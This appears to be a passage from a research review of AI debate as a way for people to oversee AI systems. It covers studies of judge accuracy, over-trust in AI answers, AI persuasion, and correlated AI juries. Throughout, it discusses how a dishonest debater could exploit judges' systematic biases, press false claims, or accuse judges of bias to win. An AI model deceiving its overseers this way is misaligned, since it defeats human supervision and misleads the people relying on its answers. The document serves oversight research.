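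A harder problem is choosing the set of questions over which to measure ε. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could ask very strange questions, most of which fall in the remaining 1%. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no answer key. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes produce better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debate stopped being useful for their work, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that the second option wasn't great, since it sets ε by how cautious developers can be while keeping debate useful, rather than by how often people are wrong.

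The comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also include a pessimistic analogy, in which the judge can tell whether any computer program will ever stop running and the debate is about one program. The verdicts relevant to that program are a tiny share of all possible verdicts, so Bob could overrule all of them. Alice would then win only if she could prove her claim without the judge's help.

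Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata, in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), argue that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. They also predict that a larger jury won't help if its members share the same bias. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision and say that researchers have paid strikingly little attention to how people make these judgments.

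### Trusting the AI by default

One common bias is to believe the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, first looked for signs of it in a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people who could chat with a model did better than either people or the model alone. On the exam questions, participants exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent no messages.

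This suggests that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right about 65% of all questions, including 65% of the ones the person doesn't know. Together they will get 75.5% right, about 10 points more than the model alone, without the person evaluating anything the model says. If the model later becomes very capable but dishonest, this person will accept every false answer to the questions they can't answer themselves. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because hard questions would also lead to longer conversations, and the pattern did not appear on the questions about stories.

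Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first said how likely they thought each answer was, then saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, without AI tools, they gave their final probabilities. Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

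The participants with these research questions got 73% right, and those without them got 74%. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting its answers without research.

On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many participants treated finding nothing that contradicted the answer as support for it, and one concluded on that basis that the AI must be right. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a layperson toward the correct answer, so poor guidance is part of the explanation.

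This experiment did not test debate, but an earlier pilot came closer. In it, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 about difficult questions. Those who also saw one argument for each answer got 73% right, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the model alone. The two sides could not reply to each other, so a full debate might have done better. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such method helped people supervise a leading model better than an adviser that argued for the answer it believed.

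They also point out that judges in real use will often know or guess what the model believes. A judge who expects a capable model to be right may favor one side before the debate begins, even if nobody says which side the model would have chosen.

### Mainstream and skeptical judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people disagree about strongly. They surveyed 650 people about it and chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 skeptics as judges. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, including one about whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o played both sides in the debates and the lone adviser in the consultancies. Both formats had three rounds, and in both the AI could cite sources and the judges could ask questions.

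The table shows how often judges were right before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved both mainstream judges and skeptics by about 7 percentage points. Consultancy made the mainstream judges worse, mainly because wrong advisers talked them out of correct answers. Mainstream judges who had been right kept their answer only 39.5% of the time when a wrong adviser contradicted them, compared with 60.9% for skeptics. Among the skeptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

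However, the two groups were almost equally accurate to begin with, so their general opinions evidently had little effect on how well they judged individual claims. Judges who were wrong and at least 70% sure of themselves provide a better test of whether debate can overcome bias. Debate corrected 33% of these judgments and consultancy 42%, a difference that could also be due to chance. Debate's clearest benefit was protecting correct opinions, since confident judges who started out right changed to a wrong answer in 13% of debates, compared with 27% of consultancies.

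Judges were overconfident with both methods. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, slightly better than always answering 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

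Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic profile and COVID-19 views and had it judge in the participant's place. After debates, it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% without a profile. But it agreed with the participant's own verdict only 66% of the time, slightly less than without a profile, so the profiles did not make it a better substitute for the participant.

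### Ten topics most people don't know

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a study with 507 participants and debates on ten scientific and technological topics. They chose topics unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic passenger planes never existed is likely to misjudge a more specific claim about how the United States regulated them.

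Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each specific claim, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Neither copy knew what the judge believed. Each participant judged only one debate or consultancy, so they couldn't improve through practice. The first row below shows the main test.

| How people reached a verdict | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
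| One judge, after a debate on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One judge, after a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Majority vote after debates | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence after debates | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the first row and in the two voting rows are statistically significant. The second row reports a test of whether a debate about one claim also helps people judge another claim on the same topic. The result is encouraging but could be due to chance.

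Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3%, which is worse than chance, to 57.6%, but they still sided with the wrong debater in 42% of cases. Ignoring their opinions and tossing a coin would have brought them to 50%, about half of the gain. The percentages match 38 correct judgments out of 92 before the debates and 53 afterwards. With a sample this small, the true accuracy after the debates could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%.

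If such judges made independent errors, it would take about 115 of them to reach a correct majority 95% of the time. But training gives a debater many chances to learn which false claims people tend to accept, so the errors may not stay independent.

Carro and colleagues tested voting by combining individual judgments they had already collected, rather than bringing new groups together. In that pool, single judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. Majority voting added only about one point, and weighted voting about four. Discussing the debate didn't improve accuracy. Participants in one condition were right 63.0% of the time after the debate and 62.2% after talking it over with each other.

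The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges, shown here without any instruction to hold a particular belief:

| AI judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models probably knew the facts already, so debate could add little. When the researchers told the models to start from a false belief, debate made some more accurate and others less. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%. The models may only have been playing a part as instructed, so this is weak evidence about how debate affects a real conviction.

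The human result is the more encouraging one, but it has limits. Carro and colleagues wrote the claims themselves and did not have experts check them. The questions required unfamiliar facts but little reasoning. The debaters also had to defend assigned claims, whereas a dishonest debater in training could look for the claims that people are worst at judging.

### Persuasion without an opponent

Current models are very good at changing people's minds when nobody argues back. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In one experiment, the persuaders tried to win people over to a position on British policy, sometimes one they had initially opposed. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the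 issues and had about eight paid hours to research them.

The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The gap narrowed when the debaters practiced against the AI. It disappeared when the models had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, with about 50 words per message instead of almost 300.

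The models' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they can make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

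These conversations are closer to consultancy than to debate, because there was no opponent to point out a false claim. The outcome measured was agreement with policies, which has no correct value, and nobody rewarded the listeners for finding the truth. The conversations therefore don't test debate, but they do show how much an opponent would have to counteract.

An AI opponent could write just as fast, but it might need several sentences to refute each false claim, and a judge might lose track of 37 disputes at once. Word limits, such as Carro and colleagues' limit of 100 words, may therefore help human judges too, although Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether shorter messages make false claims easier to spot. The effects of their conversations also faded, with the AI's effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading doesn't help much in debate, because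 the judge gives a verdict immediately.

### Can juries and warnings correct a bias?

Copies of one AI model make a poor jury because they tend to share mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of AI jurors were correlated, where 0 means they err independently and 1 means they always err together. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of one small Qwen model and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. By a standard formula, n votes with correlation c contain as much information as

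n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent votes. Seven jurors with a correlation of 0.95 are therefore worth about 1.04 independent jurors, and with a correlation of 0.7 they are worth about 1.35. Juries that mixed different families of models also did worse than independent errors would predict.

Discussion can make a jury of identical models less accurate. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, a copy that alone had the right answer changed it 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a copy that alone had the wrong answer. Requiring the copies to agree lowered the share of correct verdicts from 49% to 44%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% among seven judges drawn from different models and given different personal profiles. The profiles and the models varied together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

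People with opposite opinions, like the mainstream and skeptical judges, might correct each other's errors in a vote. But no choice of judges can remove a bias that nearly everyone shares, such as optimism about promising new ideas.

Developers could also rely only on confident judges. In the human debates that Carro and colleagues ran, judges who were at least 75% sure were right 74% of the time. Raising the cutoff to 85% left only 28% of the judgments and increased accuracy by one point, so a quarter of these were still wrong. Weighting votes by confidence has the same weakness, because people can be very sure of a common misconception. UK AISI lists how to weight judges' responses as an open research problem.

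Developers could also keep debates away from questions that people are known to misjudge. They could have expert teams check a sample of the questions that trained debaters ask, then exclude the kinds that ordinary judges often get wrong. They would have to repeat this as the debaters learned to ask new questions, and it would work only where the experts are more reliable than the judges.

It would also exclude some of the most important questions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that alignment research involves many tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. AI systems doing this research could then produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments, even without intending sabotage.

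Finally, an opponent could tell the judge about the bias, for example that people often take a lack of contrary evidence as proof. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants who were warned that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong did no better than GPT-4 alone, but a warning about a specific mistake might work better. Neither of the two debate experiments with opinionated human judges tested this, because the debaters didn't know the judges' beliefs. When Rahman and colleagues told debaters about an AI judge's profile, accuracy was 78.5%, and when they didn't, it was 77.3%.

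A dishonest debater can also accuse the judge of bias. If the judge believes every such accusation, the debater can defeat any true claim that conflicts with its story. Irving's limit on how often Bob may overrule the judge is one way to control this, but Bob could still defeat true claims that depend on only a few human verdicts.
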